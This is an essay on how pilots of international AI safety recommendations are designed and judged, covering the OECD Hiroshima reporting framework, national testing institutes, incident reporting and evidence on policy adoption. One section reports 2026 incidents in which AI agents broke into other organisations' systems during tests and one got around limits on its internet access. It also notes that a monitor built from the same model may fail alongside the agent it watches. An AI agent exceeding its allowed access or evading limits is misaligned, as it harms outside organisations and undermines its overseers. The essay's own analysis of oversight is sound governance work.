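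The most dangerous problem may be how people interpret a near miss. In 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and started a fire that disabled all the emergency cooling systems of one reactor. Operators cooled it with other pumps, and the core was undamaged. The NRC's analysts put the probability of core damage, given these failures, at 40 per cent. A plant manager could easily have concluded from the undamaged core that the reactor was safe even in a severe fire.

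The long record suggests that American plants have become safer. The NRC lists more than 50 significant precursors since 1969, but only four since 1990 and none after 2002. Earlier screening rules probably missed some precursors in the 1970s and 1980s, so the true improvement may be larger, but the simpler calculations that analysts used until 1992 may have exaggerated some early events. The NRC sensibly treats the figures as only one input to a judgement about safety. The figures also cannot show which of the NRC's many rules caused the improvement, because every American plant was subject to them.

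### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 two AI companies disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had accessed other organisations' computers during tests. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported an attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it published an account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, also investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

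These were real intrusions, but they were also near misses for something much worse, such as an agent disabling a hospital or a power grid. Nobody can yet estimate the conditional probability of that worse outcome, as the NRC would, because there are no reliable failure rates for the barriers around an AI agent. The barriers may also be far from independent. Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so an agent and the one monitoring it may both fail in the same situation. Hundreds of agents took part in one attack, which is a reason not to count each agent as a separate safeguard.

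The companies published more than they had to about some of these events, but the public record still depends heavily on what they noticed and chose to disclose. The victim of the July attack publicly reported it before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source. Anthropic disclosed its incidents about three months after the earliest one.

Both companies changed their practices. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training again after another agent got around limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*,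 September 2026). A repeat so soon suggests that the first fixes were incomplete.

Governments acted too, though it is hard to say how far these incidents were the reason. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). To find out whether such measures worked, a pilot country would need the number of test runs as well as the number of incidents. A company that stops testing will have no incidents, and one that doubles its testing may have twice as many without its agents becoming any more dangerous.

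## What have pilots of international AI recommendations tested so far?

International bodies had been piloting AI recommendations for several years before the incidents of 2026. Most of these pilots tested a form or a method, for example by checking whether firms could complete a questionnaire or whether laboratories in different countries could run the same test on the same model. None measured whether a recommendation made a country safer. New laws in Europe and the United States require more of firms, and their different start dates might supply some of the missing evidence.

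### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In May 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan. By the end of the year the G7 had produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release and sharing information about incidents. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who followed the code, and the OECD drew up a questionnaire.

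The pilot of this questionnaire ran from 19 July to 6 September 2024, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework*. The presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives 9 July as the start. Twenty organisations in ten countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, universities and consultancies that audit other firms' AI. Five of the countries were outside the G7, and none of the participants came from France or Italy, which held the presidency. Because the participants were organisations rather than states, and no government changed a rule, the pilot could show how volunteers answered questions about the code but not how a country would carry it out.

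The draft, published as the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), had 53 numbered questions arranged by the code's 11 actions. The first action covers risks such as a model that helps people build chemical or nuclear weapons, copies itself, or sets off a chain of failures across a city. The OECD asked how organisations identified these risks, what metrics they used, what limitations those metrics had, and at what stages they ran tests. Some questions needed only a yes or no, such as whether the organisation had a programme to detect insider threats. Participants had to submit all their answers in one session. They could comment on the questions after each action, and at the end the OECD asked what they thought about publishing individual answers.

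The participants made these requests:

| Request | Organisations, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 |
| Allow bullet points, links and other formatting | 13 |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 |
| Explain key terms | 9 |
| Fit better with other voluntary commitments | 6 |
| Say how the OECD would use and share the answers | 6 |

The most serious complaint was probably about unclear terms, such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". If two firms define "significant incident" differently, both can answer truthfully and a reader will still learn nothing by comparing their answers. Six organisations asked how their answers would be used, and four of them were worried about exposing confidential information.

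G7 members decided to keep the pilot answers private so that participants would be candid. This was sensible for improving a form, but answers to the final version would be public. A firm might tell the OECD in confidence about a safety test that went badly, but leave it out of a document that its customers will read. The OECD could have measured the effect of publication by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants that it would publish their answers. With ten organisations in each group, the comparison would have detected only a large difference, which is the kind the G7 most needed to know about.

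### From a private pilot to public reports

The OECD launched the working version of its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* in February 2025. It has 39 questions under seven themes. The earlier version had more questions, partly because some have since been merged, and one on information security now has five parts. There is a new question about the sources of training data, and organisations can save their work and return to it later. The OECD estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete.

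One change weakened the form. In the pilot, the OECD asked which metrics organisations used to evaluate risk, but in the final version it asks whether they use any and with what caveats. The final version also leaves organisations to define unreasonable risk themselves. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* says participants were still asking for a shared glossary after the first round of reports.

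Thirteen companies had pledged to report when the framework was launched, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (OECD, 2025). The first round produced 25 reports. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed the first 20 for the OECD. Organisations described several layers of safeguards, and some developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which they would add more. Several participants said that preparing a report had clarified responsibilities and got their engineers, lawyers and executives talking to one another. This is the best evidence so far that the framework changes anything inside a firm, but it is self-reported, and nobody measured how well those people had worked together before.

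*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for two American think tanks, reviews 24 of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reports. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Thirteen organisations described their practices across the whole company, one concentrated on particular models, and the other ten did both. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can later edit or delete.

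Most organisations did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described programmes for testing models but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Bogen and colleagues partly blame questions about whether an organisation does something rather than how it does it. They also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the framework submitted a report. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all give money to Brookings, one of the two think tanks, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. These ties are less of a concern because the review was critical.

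So the pilot and the first round showed that organisations can do the reporting, at least if they want to. They provide little evidence about whether anyone follows the code. The OECD checks that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that staff will not verify the substance. They may remove an organisation if someone discovers that it has acted differently from its report.

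Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they thought it would punish honesty. It would if nobody checked the answers, because a firm that admitted a weakness would rank below one that hid the same weakness. But customers and regulators can't reward good practice if they can't tell which firms follow it. Independent audits of even a few randomly chosen answers would make comparisons much fairer.

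### Version 2.0

After a second pilot with organisations from seven countries, the OECD revised the framework and launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. The new version covers AI agents and has separate tracks for organisations that build models, build applications or use other people's systems. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, but also a preparatory school and the Paris public transport operator. Anthropic and Google, which both pledged in 2025, are not on the list, though they could still submit reports. The revision was partly meant to widen participation, and small firms may well benefit. But for catastrophic risk, one report from a developer of the most capable models matters more than dozens from firms that use them.

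Between June and September 2026, 31 organisations submitted reports. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published that November, explains that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so that readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and also see how they describe it. The first detailed results, in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, concern the 26 organisations that build or use AI agents:

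| What the organisation reported | Organisations, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 |
| How it deals with agents in risk management over a system's whole life | 16 |
| Assessing the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, as well as the model | 8 |

Six organisations with agents therefore reported no specific way of identifying the risks, in a year when agents had broken into other companies' computers. This is useful to know, and a comparable number would have been hard to work out from the 2025 reports. But the counts cover only what organisations chose to report. They also can't show a trend, because both the questions and the organisations changed between the two rounds, much as the Global Health Security Index's questions changed after COVID-19.

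Firms are also subject to other rules, so it is hard to tell whether the framework led to the practices they report. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80 per cent of the questions touch on European requirements, and that 58 per cent of those (about 46 per cent of all the questions) align strongly or partly. Reporting takes less work when a firm can reuse evidence it has gathered for the EU, but the firm would have had many of the same practices without the Hiroshima framework.

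Compulsory disclosure has changed companies' behaviour in another field. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European peers after the government made them publish the figures. Researchers could measure those emissions in tonnes and compare the companies with others not subject to the rule. The Hiroshima framework has no comparable measure or comparison group, and *Unmitigated?* describes it as voluntary, self-attested and unverified.

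A review in early 2026 recorded which of 24 AI risks 200 of the world's largest listed companies acknowledged in their public documents. Of the 100 largest, 32 per cent acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a few countries made disclosure compulsory, researchers could use these figures as a baseline and repeat the count there and elsewhere. However, a company can acknowledge a risk without reducing it, and the baseline omits several leading developers because they are not listed on a stock exchange.

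### Readiness and impact assessments

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has worked with governments instead of firms. Its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. UNESCO then developed a readiness assessment, in which a national team and outside experts review a country's laws, institutions, research, economy and digital infrastructure. Early participants included Chile, Mexico, Morocco and Senegal, and more than 60 countries have since taken part.

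Chile was one of the first countries to finish the assessment. In 2024 it updated its national AI policy, and its government sent an AI bill to Congress. The assessment may have helped, since it gave officials a list of gaps and a reason to discuss them. But Chile had already published an AI policy in 2021, before the assessment existed, so it might have revised the policy and drafted a law anyway.

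A government can complete a readiness assessment without carrying out the Recommendation, so the assessment does not test the Recommendation itself. Under the Recommendation, for example, governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or for scoring citizens' behaviour. Assessors can record whether a country has a data protection law, but to test the Recommendation, a government would have to end a surveillance programme, say, and let evaluators measure what changed. Of the five claims a pilot might support, the assessments establish one, that a government can carry out the assessment. Where a law follows, they may also have changed something measurable, but there is no comparison group to confirm it.

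With more than 60 countries starting at different times, researchers could make such a comparison after the fact, for example by checking whether countries assessed early passed AI laws sooner than similar countries still waiting. The early countries may have already been keener on AI law, so researchers would need to know what AI laws each government was preparing before it signed up. Even from a clear result, researchers would learn only about the number of laws, not their effects.

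The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has piloted a method for assessing individual AI systems. The method accompanies a treaty on AI and human rights that opened for signature in September 2024. Assessors describe where and how people will use the system, consult those it may affect, judge how serious and reversible each possible harm is, and plan how to reduce it. Pilots can measure whether assessors complete these steps and how long they take. Giving the same system to two teams working separately would be more informative. If one team listed eight serious harms, the other listed seven, and only two appeared on both lists, the result would depend too much on who carried out the assessment for governments to rely on it.

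### Joint tests by national institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes published results from a joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They tested its general knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and how often it invented facts when answering from a text. A larger group later ran tests in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and a further exercise covered AI agents.

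The institutes mainly wanted to know whether they could get the same result from the same model, and they found that small differences in method affected the scores. Suppose one institute finds that a model refuses 90 per cent of 500 dangerous requests, and another finds that it refuses 84 per cent of a different 500. Chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than about 4 percentage points, so the institutes should suspect that their requests or their marking differ. The laboratories that analysed swipes for the IAEA also had to agree before governments could rely on their results. But a model may answer differently when a tester rewords the question, while a uranium particle's composition does not depend on which laboratory analyses it.

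The American and British institutes also tested two models before release in late 2024, a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the Claude tests, the American institute got around the model's safeguards in most cases with methods that were already public, which showed that outside testers can find real weaknesses before a launch. But the companies had volunteered, and no result would have obliged them to delay. Joint tests have therefore shown that governments can test models together and get meaningful results, but they can't show whether developers would comply with a testing requirement they disliked.

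### Laws that start on different dates

Laws can act as unplanned pilots when they begin at different times, because places that start later can serve as a comparison for those that start earlier. The European Union and several American states now regulate developers of the most capable models. The rules overlap a good deal, but the dates and deadlines differ:

| Law | When the duties start | Time allowed to report a serious incident |
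|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |

Illinois also has a law on frontier developers. In principle, these state laws seem to offer a good natural experiment. An evaluator might compare how quickly developers report incidents in New York before and after January 2027, with California as a control because its rules will not change that month.

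The same few companies are subject to all of these laws, so almost all of the effect of one state's law spills over into the others. Suppose five developers each set up a round-the-clock team to meet New York's deadline, and their average time to report an incident falls from ten days to three. They will probably send the report to California at the same time, so a comparison of the two states will show no effect from New York's deadline.

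Simply comparing the years before and after a law does not solve this. Companies know the start date long in advance and may change their procedures early, which makes the earlier period look better than it would have without the law. Several leading developers also published safety policies before any law required it, so some of what California now requires was already in place. A surge in reports after July 2026 could be due to that month's agent incidents rather than any law.

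The laws cover slightly different sets of firms, so researchers could still compare developers just above one of the thresholds with developers just below it. Europe's strictest duties generally begin at models trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's law starts at 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. There may be only two or three firms on each side of a threshold, and those near it can choose to stay under it, so this would produce case studies more than statistics.

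One advantage of the overlap is that several regulators may receive reports of the same incident. If a developer has to tell New York within three days and California within fifteen, officials could compare the two reports and see how much of the early one was wrong. They could also compare how soon each office replied, whether it warned anyone, and whether the developer then fixed the problem. These comparisons would be good evidence about which reporting rules officials can carry out and which deadlines produce useful reports, but not about which state's residents are safer.

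### A pilot of the September 2026 proposals

In September 2026 more than 20 leaders issued a statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, with proposals on testing and incident reporting. Countries could try these measures for two years and evaluate them, provided that they keep incident reporting separate from information sharing. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the American standards agency, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated public authority. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. A developer might report every incident on time and still tell other developers nothing that would help them avoid the next one, so evaluators should measure both.

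The best pilot country for testing would be one where a frontier developer is based, because its government can require access to a model before release. Evaluators could then check how well the national institute tests models. A developer would prepare 40 versions of a model, hide a dangerous flaw in 20 of them, and ask the institute to identify those 20, much as dummy weapons might be hidden in some of the bunkers during a practice inspection. If the institute finds 12 of the 20, its detection rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 36 to 81 per cent. The number of sound versions it wrongly flags also matters. The test would show how well the institute finds the kinds of flaw that people thought to plant, which may not be the kinds that cause a catastrophe.

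For incident reporting, evaluators need to know how many incidents nobody reported. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their solution would work here. It needs two separate lists, for example incidents that developers reported and incidents that hospitals, banks and other users reported:

total incidents ≈ (number on first list × number on second list) / number on both lists

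Suppose developers report 40 incidents, users report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers reported 12 of the users' 30 incidents, or 40 per cent. If they report the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. In practice, serious incidents are more likely to reach both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The estimate is still much better than assuming that the 58 different incidents on the two lists are the only ones.

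Countries with no frontier developer could run this second exercise nearly as well as countries that have one, because their hospitals and banks use the same models. They can also find faults that the developer's own country would miss. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Kiswahili, and Kenyan testers are more likely to notice. If the same developer serves ten such countries, combining their lists might reveal a fault that would look like chance in any one country.

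They could see far less of what happens inside the developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a developer's own tests, and a government without jurisdiction over that developer could not have made it report the incident. Such a government would depend on the host government to pass on warnings. A pilot could check whether it does by recording when the host and its partners each learned of an incident.

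Neither kind of country could show whether a developer would accept a test result that blocked a valuable release, unless such a result came up during the two years. A small country's pilot might also give misleading results about its rules. If a developer stops offering a model to five million people rather than submit it for testing, that shows how little the country's market is worth to the developer. The developer might well accept the same requirement if the whole European Union imposed it.

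## Do governments act on pilot results?

Governments sometimes act on evidence from elsewhere, but the strength of the evidence often matters less than whether the policy is cheap and fits something they already do. No experiment has tested how national governments respond to pilots of policies against catastrophic risk. The closest studies looked at mayors, city departments and officials at development workshops, and most of these were considering much simpler measures.

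### Mayors who heard about research

Brazil's 5,570 municipalities have elected mayors with a good deal of power over local schools, health care and taxes. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with the national confederation of municipalities. In the larger, they randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session about trials in which more people paid their taxes after receiving a reminder letter. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors came.

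Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. In the control group, 32 per cent were. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, but only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised it by about 4 points. An international body that invites every government to hear the results of a pilot should probably expect an effect closer to 4 points than to 10.

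Reminder letters cost little, and few people object to them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may have responded just to hearing about the idea, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The session had no effect on the use of another common tax policy, rewards for paying, so it probably did more than make mayors keener to collect tax.

The other experiment involved 764 officials, mostly mayors, who estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. The researchers then offered each official the results of one study from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. On average the officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see the results. Those who saw them moved their estimates towards the study's finding, though about a quarter did not change their estimates.

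The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but they did not distinguish between studies from the United States and those from poorer countries. They may have thought the American research was better in some other way. Even so, the result is worrying for national pilots, since a measure that works in a rich volunteer country may fail in a poorer one.

### Cities that tested a policy and dropped it

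Even governments that run a trial often do not act on the result. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. Most tested the wording of a letter or email, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid traffic fine. On average, the new versions raised the share of people who responded as the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 per cent.

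When the researchers contacted the departments in 2021 and 2022, the cities had kept the tested version in only 27 per cent of cases. These policies should have been easy to adopt, because city staff had helped to design them and any legal or political objections had come up before the trial.

| Trials in which | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| The estimated effect was negative | 25% |
| The effect was positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
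| The effect was positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| The city's contact person had left | 19% |
| The contact person still worked there | 33% |
| The city had sent no such message before | 12% (6 of 52) |
| The city had changed a message it already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |

Cities were almost as likely to keep a message that seemed to do harm as one that clearly worked. Adoption did rise with the size of the effect, from 17 per cent in the bottom third of trials to 38 per cent in the top third, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

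The last two rows show by far the largest difference. Researchers and staff of similar units had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points between new and existing messages, but the actual gap was 55 points. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. An existing letter goes out every month without anyone having to think about it, while someone has to decide to send a new one. The gap was just as large within a single city, and for emails that cost almost nothing to send, so differences in money or competence between cities do not explain it.

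Forgetting doesn't explain why some cities didn't adopt successful messages either. Of 15 staff members who said they remembered their trial's results, 14 recalled them correctly. City employees who had not adopted the message said that attention from their leaders would help most, and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes.

This suggests attaching a pilot to something that will continue anyway. A country that wants to try AI incident reporting could add questions to the forms that hospitals and banks already send their regulators, and the questions would stay there after the trial ended. A new office with two years of donor funding might close even if it did well. But some measures against catastrophic risk, such as an institute that tests AI models, need a new organisation, and their organisers should find a permanent budget before the pilot starts.

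### How officials read a result

Officials who do pay attention to a pilot can still misread it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 162 people, including government officials, aid agency staff and researchers, at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants rated the likelihood of various effects of a development programme, saw new results, and then rated them again. The study randomly varied both the result and the width of its confidence interval.

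An ideal reader would combine old beliefs and new evidence like this:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

k = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of result)

Suppose an official expects a measure to prevent 10 per cent of accidents, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a pilot finds that it prevented 30 per cent. If the pilot's standard error is also 5 points, the weight on its result, k, is 25/50, and the official's estimate should rise to 20 per cent. If the standard error is 15 points, which is more realistic with a handful of countries, k is 25/250 and the estimate should rise only to 12 per cent. An official who ignores the difference in standard error will estimate 20 per cent in both cases.

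Participants made a milder version of this mistake. They also responded more to results that beat their expectations than to results that fell short. Together, the two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than an ideal reader with the same initial beliefs would. Their stated range of uncertainty could also be 31 per cent too narrow. Officials were about as biased as researchers, but they started out more optimistic and more certain, despite knowing less about the programmes.

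Hjort and colleagues, by contrast, found little sign that Brazilian officials favoured good news, although the estimates were imprecise. Vivalt and Coville's test was more direct, because they controlled which results people saw. But only 31 per cent of those eligible at the workshops took part, and officials who attend a week-long workshop on evaluation are not typical of officials in general.

Vivalt and Coville found that people took uncertainty into account better when they saw a study's sample size instead of the equivalent confidence interval. The summary of a national pilot should therefore state, next to the main result, how many countries had the measure and how many did not.

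### Learning, imitation, competition and pressure

A policy can spread after a pilot even if no government learned from the results. Political scientists usually distinguish four reasons why one government follows another. It may learn that the policy works, or it may imitate a government it admires without checking whether the policy works. It may be competing for business, for example by delaying a costly rule until its neighbours have one too. Or a more powerful government or a lender may put pressure on it.

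*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) found evidence that learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion all helped spread smoking restrictions among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. The effect of imitation faded fastest. Larger cities imitated less than smaller ones, learned more from others, and worried less about losing customers to nearby towns. However, the paper inferred learning from how widespread restrictions already were in a city's state, which shows that the city had the opportunity to learn, but not that it examined the results.

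Governments that do learn from a pilot may care about effects its evaluators didn't measure. In *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (2010), Fabrizio Gilardi studied cuts to unemployment benefits in rich democracies. Left-wing governments responded more to the policy effects of cuts in other countries, while right-wing governments responded more to the effects on the governing party's chances of re-election. Evaluators of a national pilot could usefully record its political consequences too, such as whether firms sued or the minister lost popularity.

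The best sign that governments learn from pilots is that they react differently to good and bad results. If a safety rule spreads as fast after a failed pilot as after a successful one, governments are probably copying each other or yielding to pressure. The IAEA's inspection protocol spread after successful trials, but American leadership and alarm about Iraq also played a part.

If governments are mostly waiting for their competitors to adopt the rule, a pilot showing that it works will change little, and the organisers would do better to arrange for several countries to adopt it on the same day.

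### Why so few countries volunteer

A pilot country pays for the trial and takes the political risk, while every other government can use the findings for free. In *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980), the legal scholar and economist Susan Rose-Ackerman argued that this could leave a federal system with few new policies, even though people often praise federalism for encouraging experiments. A politician who tries a new policy may lose the next election if it fails, but can instead wait and copy what succeeds elsewhere.

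Suppose that a pilot costs the country that runs it $20 million, and that the findings are worth $40 million to each of 50 governments. Any one of them would gain by running the pilot if nobody else did, but would gain twice as much if another country ran it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the governments decide separately and all behave alike, each will be indifferent between volunteering and waiting when

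cost = value of the findings × chance that nobody else volunteers

With N governments, a cost of c and a value of b, it follows that

chance that nobody volunteers at all = (c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

The chance that no government volunteers is 25 per cent with two governments and 49 per cent with 50. So a larger group is less likely to produce even one volunteer, although it would gain far more in total. If an international body pays half the cost, the chance that none of the 50 volunteers falls to 24 per cent. Real governments also talk to each other, so an international body can ask a suitable country to go first.

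Koleman Strumpf, in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002), showed that separate governments can run as many experiments as a central government would, or more, even when each can free-ride on the others' results. The outcome depends largely on how similar the governments are. If Kenya's government doubts that a Danish result applies to Kenya, it gains less by waiting for Denmark and has more reason to run its own trial. Differences between countries can therefore make governments more willing to run pilots, although they also make the results harder to generalise.

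*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, describes another problem. Governments choose what to test as well as whether to test, and if one tests a policy that suits everybody, the others will wait for its results. If it tests a version that suits only itself, the others have to run their own experiments, and it can learn from those too. In their model, governments therefore choose policies that differ too much from one another. For instance, three countries might pilot incident reporting, but one might cover only hospitals, another only banks, and the third might make reporting voluntary. Each would learn something about its own rule, but nobody could combine the results.

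One proposal is to let governments experiment separately and then have a central authority impose one policy on all of them. Each government would like its own policy to be chosen, so it has a reason to run a trial and to test a policy that others could accept. International bodies can rarely impose a policy, but they could promise to base their recommendation on the pilot that does best. The pilots would need strict rules on spending, because Chinese officials competing for promotion put more money into their policy experiments than other places later spent on the same policies.

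### WHO's Universal Health and Preparedness Review

WHO announced the Universal Health and Preparedness Review, a new way of reviewing countries' readiness for health emergencies, in November 2020 and was still calling it a pilot in 2025. A government first examines its own preparedness with groups outside government and ministries other than health. Representatives of three other countries then question it at a meeting open to all WHO members, and the government follows up on their recommendations. In the slides for the first such meeting, *Universal Health and Preparedness Review* (2024), WHO promises to respect sovereignty and avoid "naming-and-shaming".

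The first country tried the national part in December 2021. WHO's slides give December 2020, but that is probably a mistake, because the World Health Assembly, in which all members vote, did not ask for a plan to guide the pilot until 2021. By May 2023, the Central African Republic, Iraq, Portugal, Sierra Leone and Thailand had taken part.

On 25 January 2024, WHO's Executive Board recommended continuing the pilot and asked for a report on its lessons. WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eighth meeting* (2024) puts the cost of carrying out the decision at $16.08 million over 22 months. It also lists four of the five pilot countries among the sponsors, including Portugal as a member of the European Union. These four countries had useful experience of the review, but they also had an interest in continuing it.

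The Board decided to continue the programme before half of it, the global peer review, had been tried. The first such review took place almost three weeks later, on 13 and 14 February. According to Chungong (2024), in *Update on Universal Health and Preparedness Review (UHPR)*, the Central African Republic, Portugal and Thailand went before panellists from Cameroon, Luxembourg and Sierra Leone, and more than 180 people attended. Chungong, the WHO director responsible for the programme, said the meeting had shown the value of the review and kept preparedness high on the political agenda. Even earlier, in October 2023, a draft of the pandemic agreement had proposed that its parties set up a global peer review by the end of 2026.

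The report on lessons reached the Board in early 2025. The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, summarises it in a critical commentary (PHM 2025). By then, eight countries had completed the national part of the review, and three of them had also completed the peer review. Governments said the review had brought ministries together, given health ministers more influence and clarified what they needed to spend. The World Medical Association's *Universal health and preparedness review* (2025), a statement to the same meeting, also stressed cooperation between sectors.

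WHO acknowledged in its report that the process could take several months, which put some governments off, and that it competed for attention with treaty negotiations and other reforms. WHO also thought that interest was uneven partly because the review was a pilot. Governments may hesitate to put work into a review that might not last, which makes it less likely to last.

PHM objected that the report gave little evidence for its "glowing language" about benefits, and that most of this language came from the reviewed governments. It doubted that anyone could tell whether the review made countries better able to respond to an emergency. It also saw the review as part of a history of rich countries pressing poor ones to build up their defences while escaping scrutiny of their own part in global health threats. Of the eight countries that had completed the national part of the review, only Portugal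 is rich.

The complaint about evidence seems right. The reports of better cooperation are plausible, but evaluators could have compared reviewed countries with similar ones still waiting for a review, using preparedness budgets or the speed of response to small outbreaks. So far, the pilot has shown that governments can carry out the review and that some of them like it.

The Board's discussion questions in 2025 covered how to attract more countries and fit the review into other programmes, but not whether to stop it. In May 2025, WHO's *Strengthening the global architecture for health emergency prevention, preparedness, response and resilience* (2025) counted 11 countries with voluntary assessments and repeated the aim of expanding participation. At the pace since December 2021, assessing the remaining 183 members would take nearly 60 years. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026)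 describes an event at which the health minister of the Central African Republic praised the review. By autumn 2026, WHO appears to have made no decision to end the pilot or make the review permanent.

It would be unclear what to base such a decision on. WHO's *Universal health and preparedness review* (2024), the Board's text, asks for "lessons learned, implications, benefits, challenges, and options for the next steps", but sets no criterion for success. The slides list expected benefits, including steadier investment in preparedness, but don't specify how large an increase would count as success or by when.

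The Board could have set a target before the second group of countries began. For example, it could have agreed to recommend the review to all members if, within two years, the pilot countries fixed at least half of the weaknesses the review found, and more than similar countries that had only had WHO's older Joint External Evaluation. If they fixed no more than those similar countries, WHO would have had a clear reason to stop and spend the money on something else.

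## When is a pilot worth the delay?

WHO's preparedness review has been a pilot for almost five years, and most governments have neither tried nor rejected it in that time. A pilot takes time as well as money, and the delay is worthwhile only if governments then make a better decision than they would have made at the start.

### What the information is worth

Economists define the value of information as the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. If governments would do the same thing whatever a pilot's results, the information has no value.

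Suppose governments are considering a measure for the next 20 years. There is a 60 per cent chance that it works and brings the world 100 units of benefit a year, and a 40 per cent chance that it fails and does 40 units of harm a year. Its expected net benefit is therefore 60 − 16 = 44 units a year. A three-year pilot would show for certain whether it works.

| What governments do | Calculation | Expected gain |
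|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep the measure | 20 × 44 | 880 |
| Wait for the pilot, then choose correctly | 17 × 0.6 × 100 | 1,020 |
| Wait, but adopt after only 60% of positive results | 0.6 × 1,020 | 612 |
| Wait, then adopt whatever the result | 17 × 44 | 748 |
| Adopt now and repeal after three years if it fails | 20 × 60 − 3 × 16 | 1,152 |

If governments follow the pilot's result, waiting for it is worth 140 more than adopting the measure now and keeping it. Waiting spares them 17 years of a measure that might fail, which is worth 17 × 16 = 272, but the three-year delay loses 3 × 44 = 132.

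The pilot is worth the wait only if governments adopt the measure after at least 86 per cent of positive results (880/1,020). The American cities that tested letters kept only 30 per cent of those that clearly worked. This threshold assumes that governments would have adopted the measure at once without a pilot. If they would have done nothing, even 612 is a large gain.

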